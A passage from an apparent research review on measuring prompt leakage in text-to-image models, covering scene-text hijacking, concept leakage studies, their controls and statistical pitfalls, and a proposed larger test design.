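of which the judge caught 10.4 points, or 78%. Its overall rate is still close to the truth because the false alarms and missed cases nearly cancel out.

In *When Scene Text Hijacks the Scene*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) dealt with spelling failures before the test began. They tried nine open generators on 200 text-writing prompts, kept the four that wrote best, and added two commercial ones. They also blurred or covered the writing before judging each image, because a judge looking for a dog might just read the word "dog". For comparison, they generated images from the same prompts with a meaningless word in place of the text.

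The paper reports text accuracy next to leakage instead of calculating a conditional rate. This makes little difference for the two commercial generators, which wrote the key word correctly in 92% of their strong leaks. The four open generators wrote it correctly in only 24% of theirs. Many of the remaining leaks may be a different failure, in which the generator drew what the word means instead of writing it. A conditional rate for each generator would separate the two failures.

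Their most striking result is that GPT-Image-2 leaked on 59 of 60 targets, such as adding a dog or turning the background into a beach. But a target counted if any of six attempts succeeded. If each attempt had an independent 40% chance of leaking, at least one would succeed 1 − 0.6^6 ≈ 95% of the time. The result is much stronger evidence of how easily someone could exploit the weakness on purpose than of how often an ordinary user would see it.

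### What nobody has scaled up yet

The test of 171 words scaled up only part of the 2022 study. It used each word alone as a prompt, so the rate for ambiguous words in ordinary sentences is still unknown. It also left out concept leakage, such as the golden fish that DALL-E 2 drew for "a fish and a gold ingot". No published study seems to have measured such leakage on a large, unselected set of prompts with controls.

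The 110 leakage prompts from Kaplan and colleagues have controls, but they include only prompts that had already failed. *DeLeaker* (Ventura, Toker and colleagues, 2025) presents a much larger collection of 1,130 human-verified examples in which features pass between similar things, such as a raccoon and a possum. Each example pairs a prompt with an image that already shows leakage (Ventura and colleagues, 2026 conference slides). The collection is therefore useful for testing a remedy, but it can't be used to calculate a failure rate.

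The third project, by Kaplan and colleagues, took 1,053 ordinary prompts from two general benchmarks and examined 15,950 pairs of words or phrases within them. For each pair, they generated one image from the first item's encoding in the full prompt and, as a control, another from that item alone. In 10.7% of pairs, the second item appeared in the full-prompt image but not in the control. This rate comes from unselected prompts, but it describes images made from isolated pieces of a prompt. It also includes harmless cases, such as "old" affecting the encoding of "man" in "an old man".

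The missing test would be fairly easy to build from the pattern behind "a fish and a gold ingot". With 30 nouns for the first object and 20 phrases like "gold ingot" for the second, a program could write 600 test prompts, then delete the modifier from each to make 600 controls. A language model could remove combinations in which the modifier doesn't suit the first noun, such as "wooden" with "cloud". The judge would check whether both objects are present and, if so, whether the first has the modifier's property. Comparing how often it does in the test and control images that contain both objects would show how much leakage the modifier causes.

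It would take more work to scale up the four 2022 prompts that describe an ambiguous word without using it, such as the one about a long-necked bird and a construction site. A language model could write similar descriptions for many of the 171 words, and people would need to check that each description fits only one meaning.
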